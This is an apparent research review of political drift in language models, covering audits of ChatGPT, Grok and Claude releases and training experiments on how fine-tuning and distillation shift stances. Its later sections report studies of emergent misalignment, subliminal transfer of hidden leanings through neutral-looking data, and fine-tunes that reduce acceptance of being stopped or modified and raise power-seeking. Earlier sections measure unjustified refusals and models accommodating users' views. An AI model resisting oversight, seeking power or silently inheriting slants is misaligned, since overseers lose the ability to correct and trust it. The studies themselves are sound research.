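Audits of released models have consistently found that answers change over time, but their findings differ on the direction, partly because they measure different things. Some score a model's position on an issue, while others count refusals or check whether a model helps both political sides equally well. A model can change on one of these measures without changing on the others.

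### Movement between left and right

The best-known claim of political drift, that ChatGPT has moved to the right, comes from *"Turning Right"?* (Liu, Panwang and Gu, 2025). The researchers ran an adapted Political Compass Test more than 3,000 times on several versions of ChatGPT. Newer versions scored significantly further right than older ones, although they stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant. With so many runs, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test used only one set of propositions, and other questions might have shown a different shift.

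*Changing Tunes* followed frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks. Every week, the researchers asked the same 200 questions on 12 political topics and tracked where the answers fell on a left–right spectrum. The answers generally stayed neutral but drifted, increasingly to the right. The shifts were small overall but larger for some topics and models, and they often coincided with the release of a new version. The answers also became more hedged over time.

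The timing suggests that new versions caused much of the movement, because shifts caused by models picking up news through web search should have followed events instead of releases. However, a new version usually has newer training data, and the researchers based their questions on real changes in regulation. A question about the effects of a tariff may deserve a different answer once the tariff has been in force for six months. The design therefore cannot fully separate a change in a model's lean from a change in the facts available to it.

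Hedging could also explain the movement. Suppose a model leans left on 40 of 100 questions, right on 10 and neither way on 50. A later version hedges more and leans left on 24, right on 6 and neither way on 70. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average moves from −0.30 to −0.18. That looks like a shift to the right, although the later version gives fewer right-leaning answers.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite pattern on moral questions. The study had 21 models from six developers rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same scenes. In most scenes, someone violates a single moral principle. For example, a girl who defies her father by taking the car after her curfew violates authority, and an employee who jokes with competitors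 about his company's bad year violates loyalty. Among people, liberals give more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservatives weigh all five more equally.

On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the public did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models differed more from the human ratings. The later OpenAI models clustered together, separate from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and were especially lenient about disloyalty. If this difference reflects drift, OpenAI's models moved toward the pattern of moral judgment associated with liberals.

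Kirgis compared the models at one time, and later models are usually also more capable, so the study cannot separate the effect of a model's age from that of its ability. Ratings for most OpenAI models and both xAI models came from answer probabilities, while ratings for the others came from ten sampled answers. This difference in method could account for part of the gap between developers. Kirgis suggests that the leniency about loyalty may have a non-political cause, since developers train directly for honesty, which often conflicts with loyalty.

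### Changes without a left–right score

Cen and colleagues collected answers from models almost daily during the 2024 US election campaign. Only some of the models had web search. The researchers looked for any kind of change by tracking how the answers' embeddings moved over time.

Cen and colleagues found both gradual drifts and abrupt shifts. Some matched updates announced by developers, and others have no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across questions. The researchers think developers may have adjusted their safeguards after events such as debates and scandals, but could not trace the changes to specific causes. Embeddings also cannot show whether a change was political or only stylistic.

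Many of the models refused to predict the winner, so Cen and colleagues inferred predictions from their answers to questions about exit polls. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 40% of all voters will give a certain answer. If everyone voted for one of the two, these figures imply that 40% voted for Harris, because 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40. The models' answers were inconsistent, implying a Harris win on some questions and a Trump win on others. Investigators therefore need many indirect questions to infer a position behind a refusal.

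*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals. In biweekly runs, it asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 texts from Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, in English and Chinese, and records which texts they refuse. It also runs the texts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful content. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, offensive or one-sided wording is less likely to have caused a refusal.

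Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. Dai and colleagues also found changes that OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more of the material about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail abortion pills.

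Dai and colleagues treat such coincidences as leads for further investigation. Some of the rises could also be due to chance. The 52 topic categories average 60 texts each, so at these refusal rates a typical category has only one or two refusals per round, and three or four more would look like a sharp rise. With this many categories and several models, some rises of that size will happen by chance. A rise that lasts for several rounds is stronger evidence of a real change. Even then, a refusal to repeat an encyclopedia text does not show which side the model would take on the issue.

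### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

The New York Times test of July 2025 showed how much a system prompt can change Grok's answers. Timoneda later compared two releases of Grok through the API, so the chat product's system prompt is an unlikely cause of the differences between them.

Timoneda ran 250 conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and 250 with Grok 4.3 in July. In each one, a scripted user revealed a view on abortion over seven turns, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Each release had 50 conversations with each of five types of user, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, which gave 150 answers per type. GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer took a position and scored those that did from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

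| User | Grok 3 took a position | Grok 3 average score | Grok 4.3 took a position | Grok 4.3 average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | None | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 (two answers) | 16% | 0.83 |

When Grok 3 took a position, it largely agreed with both strongly liberal and strongly conservative users. Grok 4.3 largely agreed only with the conservatives. It still gave them very restrictive answers, and it took a position with them much more often than Grok 3 had, but its answers to strongly liberal users were slightly on the restrictive side of the midpoint.

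Both releases gave moderately liberal users answers with the same average score, so accommodation ended only for strong liberals. The later release answered moderately conservative users more often, but its answers were closer to the midpoint. Grok 3 gave strongly conservative users only two answers, which are too few for a comparison.

Averaging all the responses, with refusals scored as a neutral 5, would have hidden most of the change. Grok 3 averages 5.10 by this method and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72, a difference of only 0.38. Both averages consist mostly of fives, because Grok 3 refused 87% of the time and Grok 4.3 refused 80%. Without the refusals, the averages are 5.7 and 3.6.

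Scoring refusals at 5 and averaging across user groups both make the change look smaller. For strongly liberal users, the average score among answers that took a position fell by 4.8 points. When refusals are included and scored at 5, Grok 3's average for these users is 5 + 0.227 × 4.24 = 5.96 and Grok 4.3's is 5 − 0.293 × 0.59 = 4.83, a fall of 1.1 points. Averaging over all five kinds of user reduces the fall to 0.38 points, because the averages for the three middle groups changed by about 0.1 or less.

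Pressing for an answer also affected how many replies could be scored. Grok 3 took a position in only 3 of its 250 first replies to the question, so an audit that asked only once would have had almost nothing to score for it. Of its 100 scored answers, 84 came after the second push. Grok 4.3 took a position in 33 first replies.

The difference for strongly liberal users is unlikely to be chance, because it appears at every stage of the conversation. After the second push, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 over 28 answers and Grok 4.3 averaged 3.9 over 15. Two judges also scored the replies Grok 4.3 gave while users were still describing their views, and its replies to strongly liberal users averaged 3.5 by the last of these statements. Scoring Grok 3's saved replies in the same way would show whether the low early scores are new in Grok 4.3.

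Every user in Timoneda's February conversations revealed something about their views, so the comparison cannot show whether Grok's default answer changed. It also cannot show when the change happened, because xAI released other versions between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. The finding covers only the answers users received, not what Grok would have answered if it had never refused. Depending on whether every refusal is given the lowest or the highest possible score, the average for strongly liberal users could range from 2.1 to 9.8 for Grok 3 and from 1.3 to 8.4 for Grok 4.3. Timoneda notes that the change fits Elon Musk's public statements, but that nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended it. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved its answers.

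### What developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure the political behaviour of their own models, but their main scores do not measure whether a model leans left or right.

In OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-5 scored about 30% lower on bias than GPT-4o and o3. The evaluation has five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to neutral to charged conservative, to test whether a model stays objective when a user is provocative. The judge looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

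GPT-5 did better than the older models on all five faults. The improvement is small in absolute terms: a 30% reduction from the worst scores, 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, is about 0.03 or 0.04. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones. From a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of bias, partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions.

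A lower score could mean that either a left-leaning or a right-leaning model had become more neutral. OpenAI built the evaluation both to train and to test its models, so scores may improve more on these questions than on others.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model helps both political sides equally well. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In one pair, the requests take opposing Democratic and Republican views on healthcare. A Claude model grades whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records refusals and whether the replies acknowledge opposing views.

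Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the requests, down from 5.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user of a position.

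This 3.4-point gain is probably not just noise. If every pair were scored pass or fail and the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points. The true margin is wider because each topic has nine pairs, but results within a topic would have to be very strongly correlated for chance to explain the whole gain.

Users of Anthropic's chat product may not have noticed any change. Its system prompt tells Claude to be even-handed, and with that prompt Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 and other recent Claude models.

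These figures can't be compared directly with earlier ones, because Anthropic updates the evaluation regularly and warns that scores for older models differ from those in previous system cards. Claude Opus 4.1's score of 95% in November 2025 also came from a test that used the chat product's system prompt. Comparing models over a longer period would require running all the older models on the current version of the test. The September figures also don't cover Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

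A model can also score high for even-handedness and still have a lean. It could write equally good essays for both sides but favour one when someone asks for its opinion. Some of Anthropic's requests ask for opinions, but most ask for other kinds of help.

### The audits side by side

| Audit | Models | Timing and repeats | Instrument and scoring | Result | What the design cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
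| Liu and colleagues | Several versions of ChatGPT | Over 3,000 tests | Adapted Political Compass Test; compass scores | Newer versions further right, but still left-libertarian | More neutral or less consistent answers |
| *Changing Tunes* | Frontier models from three developers | Weekly for 36 weeks | 200 questions; left–right position and hedging | Small rightward movement and more hedging | New facts about the policies; hedging as the cause of the movement |
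| Cen and colleagues | 12 models | Almost daily, July to November 2024 | 12,606 election queries; embeddings | Gradual and abrupt changes, often mild but persistent | Changes in style |
| Dai and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek and OpenAI's filter | Biweekly in 2025 | Texts on 421 topics; refusals | GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1; unannounced rises on some topics | Chance rises among many categories |
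| New York Times | Grok | Successive system prompts up to July 2025 | 41 political questions; left–right position | Over half the answers moved right and about a third left | Different results on other questions |
| Timoneda | Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 | February and July 2026; 50 conversations per kind of user | Abortion conversations; stance from 0 to 10, with refusals separate | Accommodation of strong liberals ended | A change in the default answer; an earlier change in a release between the two |
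| Kirgis | 21 models from six developers | One comparison; probabilities or ten answers per scene | 116 moral scenes; ratings from 0 to 4 | More capable models further from the public, in a liberal direction | Ability, instead of release date, as the cause |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 | One comparison, October 2025 | About 500 prompts; bias from 0 to 1 | About 30% less bias | Errors by a judge that was also one of the models tested |
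| Anthropic | Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 | One comparison, September 2026 | 1,350 pairs of requests; graded by Claude | Even-handedness up from 94.9% to 98.3% | Errors by a judge from the same developer |

### Has ChatGPT moved to the right?

The versions that Liu and colleagues tested probably did move right on the Political Compass. Other instruments do not show the same movement across OpenAI's models. Santurkar and colleagues' survey scores are weak evidence of a small move towards liberals' views in the models that preceded ChatGPT, and Kirgis found that later models' moral ratings were more liberal than the public's. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both leaned left by default when Törnberg and Schimmel tested them in April 2026. *Changing Tunes* does report rightward movement, but the movement was small and varied between models. These findings could all be correct, because they cover different versions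 and topics, but they do not support a claim that ChatGPT has moved steadily to the right.

ChatGPT's rightward shift on the compass could come from greater neutrality. It started left of centre, so any move towards the centre is also a move to the right. Less consistent answers can have the same effect, because they tend to score nearer the centre. To separate the explanations, an investigator could look at topics on which the older version leaned right. Greater neutrality would move those answers left, towards the centre, while a general shift to the right would move them further right.

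Some evidence fits the neutral explanation, including OpenAI's lower bias scores and the increase in hedging reported in *Changing Tunes*. But in Timoneda's study, GPT-5.5 was not neutral on abortion. It took a position in 98% of its first replies to users who had revealed nothing about themselves, with an average score of 6.8, on the permissive side of the midpoint.

Less accommodation could also move ChatGPT's default answer to the right, if it once leaned left partly to please an asker who seemed to be an academic. There is little sign that recent versions accommodate users less. With a conservative asker, GPT-4o stayed left of centre on the Political Compass, while GPT-5 moved right of it. GPT-5.5 still adjusts to the user, with an average score on abortion of 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones.

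Changes in refusals are better documented than a shift to the right. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 in AI Watchman, and it did better on unjustified refusals than GPT-4o and o3 in OpenAI's evaluation. GPT-5.5 refused to take a position in only 7% of its answers on abortion. But refusals rose in 2023, when GPT-4 stopped answering most OpinionQA questions.

Such changes can move an average even if no stance has changed, and requiring the model to answer can hide them. A better test of whether ChatGPT's stances have changed would let both versions refuse, include several kinds of user, and compare stances only on questions that both versions answered. The older version could be a GPT-4o snapshot that OpenAI has not yet shut down.

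### Drift compared with the gap between developers

In Vasilyev's daily study, the expressed values of most of the chatbots drifted far less over a month than those of different developers' chatbots differed on a single day.

For changes between releases, the comparison depends on the measure. In November 2025, Anthropic tested six models from five developers for even-handedness:

| Model | Even-handedness |
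|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The full range of 31 points is about nine times the gain from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. But the top five models are within 8 points of one another, so a gain of 3.4 points could change their order. Claude, Grok and Llama had system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models being tested, graded the responses. Anthropic checked these grades against GPT-5's, and the two models agreed on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar test.

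Grok 4's score of 96% does not contradict Timoneda's finding that Grok 4.3 accommodated only one side, because the two studies tested different releases and measured different behaviour. Anthropic sent single requests for an argument or analysis, while Timoneda's users revealed their views over several turns and then pressed for an opinion. The same model can do well on Anthropic's test and still treat users unequally on Timoneda's.

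Kirgis found that models from the same developer tended to give similar moral ratings, which also suggests that the developer matters more than the release. The developer also seems to matter more for how often models refuse to take a position on abortion. In July 2026, the refusal rate ranged from 7% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Google's Gemma 4, while it differed by only 7 percentage points between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3.

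For some users, though, a new release can matter as much as the choice of developer. Among answers on abortion that took a position, GPT-5.5's average for strongly liberal users was 4.4 points higher than Grok 4.3's. The averages for Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 differed by 4.8 points for the same users.

The gap between developers also depends on the topic. On climate change, where 10 represents the scientific consensus, the other five systems averaged at least 9.4 even with strongly sceptical users. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.6 with users who had revealed nothing and 6.8 with strongly sceptical ones. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright.

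The ranking of developers by how often their models refuse may change too, so an investigator should not assume that a 2024 ranking holds for current models. In the 2024 election study, Cen and colleagues found that GPT models refused most often when asked to compare the candidates' traits, and Gemini models least often. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 was the least likely of the six systems Timoneda tested to refuse on abortion. Comparing the two studies does not measure a change directly, because they used different questions and different Google models (Gemini in 2024 and Gemma in 2026), and Timoneda counted balanced overviews as refusals.

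## How training and fine-tuning move a model's stances

Audits of released models can show that answers have changed, but not which step of training changed them. Controlled experiments can identify the step because the researchers train the models themselves. They survey copies of a model saved during training, called checkpoints, then repeat the training with different data or a different method. Most of these experiments use models with fewer than ten billion weights, so the size of an effect may not carry over to commercial models.

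### Following a model through post-training

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. They asked every checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, adapted from prompts written by people in 75 countries, and had GPT-4o score the answers for stance.

Drift magnitude, calculated with the formula given earlier, is the change in a stance's average probability over one phase of training. Drift time is the share of training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% interval of its eventual peak or low point. A drift time of 0.09 means that the model had almost reached that point after 9% of the training steps.

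The first phase was supervised fine-tuning on one of two popular datasets, neither of which was meant to teach values. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, where 72.3% of WildChat's examples on the survey's topics were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Most of the neutral WildChat examples that the researchers inspected were refusals, so the model may largely have learned to decline to answer.

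The second phase was preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues compared three methods:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate model to score answers, then rewards high scores. It penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no scoring model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as a reference.
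- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model. Its training signal fades once the chosen answer leads by a set margin.

On one of two standard preference datasets, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. Most of the other changes were smaller, but the researchers' report of "minimal to no value drift" with the two datasets is a little too strong.

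Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained on these pairs twice, once with the supporting answers as the chosen ones and once with the opposing ones. The table shows how much the probability of the chosen stance changed in Llama 3 3B after fine-tuning on WildChat.

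| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Preference training can therefore move stances a long way when the data contain a clear contrast. The ranking of the three methods is less certain. DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 20 times that of the other two, which could explain part of its lead. PPO also had a larger effect than DPO in models first trained on Alpaca, raising opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. These figures may be unreliable, however, because the paper prints identical magnitudes for Llama 3 3B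 and Qwen 3 4B, so at least one set must be wrong.

Some evidence from much larger models suggests that supervised fine-tuning matters most. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models closely resembled the production models on tests of refusals, cheating and ethical dilemmas. The tests did not cover political stances, and Google DeepMind does not extend the claim to other model families.

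Later training can override the effects of earlier training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) compared models trained on different material during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The models behaved very differently from one another after supervised fine-tuning, but converged on roughly the same behaviour after reinforcement learning without reasoning.

### When the data favour one side

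Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the balance of opinion in the training data. (This is a different team from the one that tested ChatGPT on the Political Compass.) They used OpinionQA questions on which the majority answers of two groups of Americans differed, comparing Democrats with Republicans, people with more education with those with less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they built 11 versions of the training data, raising the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

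The researchers trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion weights along five paths. Each path began with supervised fine-tuning, and four added direct preference optimisation (DPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both. In GRPO, the model answers each question eight times and earns a reward for answers that match a target. In the main experiment, only the last stage of each path used unbalanced data.

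The researchers counted how many of a model's answers matched each group's majority answer. If 70% of the training examples and 85% of the matching answers are Democratic, the amplification is 15 points. The average amplification over the unbalanced mixtures, excluding those drawn entirely from one group, can be at most 25 points. The middle column below averages the results over the three models and three pairs of groups. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below the table.

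| Training path | Average amplification | Failures to restore balance, out of 11 starting points |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.4 points | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | 16.5 points | At most 2 per model |
| Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO | 8.9 points | At most 2 per model |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 points | Llama 4, Qwen 5, OLMo 8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 points | Llama 3, Qwen 7, OLMo 0 |

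Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, which records only the answer with the highest probability. A model that learned a 70–30 split perfectly would put 70% of its probability on the Democratic answer to every question, so it would score 100% Democratic. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification fell on all five paths, most for supervised fine-tuning alone, but stayed above zero. When the models learned to write out their reasoning before choosing, their answers followed the mixture closely.

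These results come from questions that the training data had covered with different wording. On questions it had not covered, the models still moved towards the majority in the data, but in 43 of 45 combinations of model, path and group the lean was weaker than in the data.

The second experiment tested which data in the last training stage would undo a learned preference, starting from 11 checkpoints of each model that ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning always restored balance when its data was roughly balanced. DPO on balanced data barely moved the checkpoints, so it needed a clear majority of opposing answers. Paths with both DPO and GRPO often failed to restore balance with any mixture of data, perhaps partly because two earlier stages had already trained the original preference.

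Two models with the same survey score can differ in how easily their answers change. Some Llama models trained in two stages leaned Republican after the first stage and Democratic after the second, while others leaned Democratic throughout. An instruction to ignore the question and give the Republican answer flipped only 2% of Democratic answers in the models that had switched sides, compared with 14% in those that had not. But halving the weight changes from the second stage flipped 59% of answers in the models that had switched and 1% in the others.

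### Where the two studies differ

Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference data rarely changed a model's stances, while Liu and colleagues found strong amplification after DPO. Differences in the data can explain most of this discrepancy. Every preference pair in Liu and colleagues' study sets one group's answer against the other's, as do the synthetic pairs in Bhatia and colleagues' study.

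Bhatia and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also got different reinforcement learning results because they set up the training differently. Bhatia and colleagues used PPO with a penalty that kept the models near their starting point, and stances moved further when they reduced it. Liu and colleagues used GRPO with the corresponding penalty set to zero and rewarded the model directly for choosing a group's answer.

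The two studies also measured different things. The earlier one let models write free text, stay neutral or refuse, while the later one made them pick an option, so it could not have detected the shift towards neutral answers that WildChat caused. The earlier study's data are more realistic for an ordinary release, whose developers were not trying to change its politics. The later study is a better guide to what happens if the balance of opinion in the data changes, and the amplification it found persisted when the researchers mixed in general tasks.

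### Stances that pass from one model to another

Developers often train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether this passes on political and social leanings when the training questions are unrelated to those leanings. They used versions of Llama 3.1 8B with opposite leanings as teachers, and had each answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, a test of general knowledge or a set of school maths problems. They then trained three smaller models on the answers.

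On average, students leaned towards the same group as their teachers. This held for every training path, pair of groups, set of questions and student model. The result is most striking for the maths questions because, unlike them, a few of the general knowledge questions could carry political content.

This resembles subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a teacher model that is told to love cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also comes to favour cats. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Liu and colleagues also found transfer from Llama to Qwen and OLMo, though it was weakest for Qwen.

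The transfer seems to happen through the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that removing one direction from the teacher's activations while the teacher generated the training data eliminated nearly all the effect.

Deleting political text from a teacher model's answers may not stop its leanings from spreading to models trained on them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also raises this concern. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering undesirable examples out of fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. A successor model could inherit a political leaning from an undisclosed teacher through data that look neutral.

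### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its answers on others. Kaplan summarises the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on the same code had little effect when the examples included an educational reason for writing it.

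Fine-tuning a model on one political topic can also shift its stances on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with dry, academic answers. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. A multiple-choice version of the test, which needed no judge model, showed the same pattern. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt moved it in the same direction, but less far.

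A version of GPT-4.1 trained on balanced economics answers also ended up to the right of the original. Comparing the right-leaning version only with the original would therefore overstate the effect of the slant, because economics training moved the model to the right even without it. It is fairer to compare the right-leaning version with the balanced one.

Besides moving the model to the right, fine-tuning apparently made it more willing to go along with extreme prompts in general. On a test of hard-right views, scored from 0 to 1, the right-leaning version's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28. Its score on a test of hard-left views also rose, from 0.11 to 0.31.

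The direction of a shift can be hard to predict. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes training one copy of a Qwen model to support coastal teams and another to support southern ones. The political answers of both copies changed, for no clear reason.

Researchers disagree about why training on narrow data has such wide effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three explanations: the data strengthen a persona the model already contained, the model picks up on the intent the data imply, or the cause lies in the training process. It also notes that changing the judge or threshold used to score the same answers substantially changes the measured rate of emergent misalignment.

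### Graded doses of harmful advice

Kaplan studied how much harmful data it takes to cause a shift, using Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot. Each fine-tune used 6,000 medical questions. The share of questions with subtly harmful answers varied from 0% to 100% across fine-tunes, and the rest had correct answers.

The models then answered three batteries of questions, which tested whether they declined resources or access that their task did not require (self-interest), accepted being stopped or modified (oversight), and refused harmful requests. Kaplan compared each fine-tuned model with the one trained only on correct advice, because fine-tuning itself has side effects. Training on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

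The first three rows show the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest. The next two show how often Qwen gave harmful answers to new medical questions. The last row is a reading of Qwen's activations, explained below.

| Harmful share of training data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning | 0 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
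| Self-interest, Qwen without reasoning | 0 | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest, Llama | 0 | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Internal power-seeking reading, Qwen | 0% | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

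Qwen looked unaffected with reasoning on until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data, but with reasoning off the same weights gave steadily worse answers from 25% upwards. The other two test batteries were less sensitive. Qwen's acceptance of oversight fell clearly only with reasoning off, by 10 points when 75% of the training answers were harmful and by 17 points when all of them were. With reasoning on, it refused 79% of harmful requests after training on correct advice and 62% after training on entirely harmful advice.

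A little reasoning hid most of the change. When 75% of the data was harmful, self-interest scores fell 21 points without reasoning but only 5 when Qwen could reason for 256 tokens, or a few sentences. In a separate run, meaningless filler of the same length reduced the fall from 23 points to 15, though that effect is less certain. Qwen rarely concealed harmful reasoning behind an aligned answer, doing so in less than 2% of replies.

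Kaplan offers several possible explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may also let the developer's original safety training take effect. A ceiling effect explains some of the result, because reasoning pushed even the correct-advice model close to a perfect score, but it can't account for a 30-point difference.

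The contrast between the two modes is large and appears on both self-interest and medical advice, so it is unlikely to be noise. It is much less clear how general the contrast is. Kaplan tested two small models, only one of which can reason, using deliberately harmful data. Most doses had a single training run, including the 90% dose at which the change appeared. A smaller test with risky financial advice lowered self-interest scores by 41 points in Llama but only 6 in Qwen with reasoning on, and the Qwen result did not hold up under a stricter treatment of unclear replies.

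The batteries also contained no political questions. But reasoning changed Liu and colleagues' political results too, so a survey that tests a model in only one mode could miss a shift in stance.

### Reading activations as well as answers

The internal readings in the table come from a method by Nghiem and colleagues. It compares a model's activations on replies that show a trait, such as power-seeking, with its activations on replies that don't, and finds the direction that separates them. Kaplan measured how far each fine-tune had moved along that direction, as a percentage of the movement produced by training on 100% harmful data. On Qwen, this reading rose with the share of harmful data even when the model's answers after reasoning had not changed.

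Such readings are sensitive, but they can be misleading on their own. Training Qwen on only correct advice moved its power-seeking reading about twice as far as then switching to harmful advice did, yet it made the model's answers on self-interest no worse. Two training runs on the same data also produced readings that differed by up to about 20% of the full movement. The readings show that a model has changed, but researchers need to compare them with those from a harmless fine-tune, and with the model's answers, to show that the change matters.

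Activations can also help identify what caused a change in a model's stances. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that comparing a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning can reveal the subject of the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning can predict how it will score on different questions afterward.

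Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of activation directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to the original model produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. Both results support the persona explanation, at least for the model tested.

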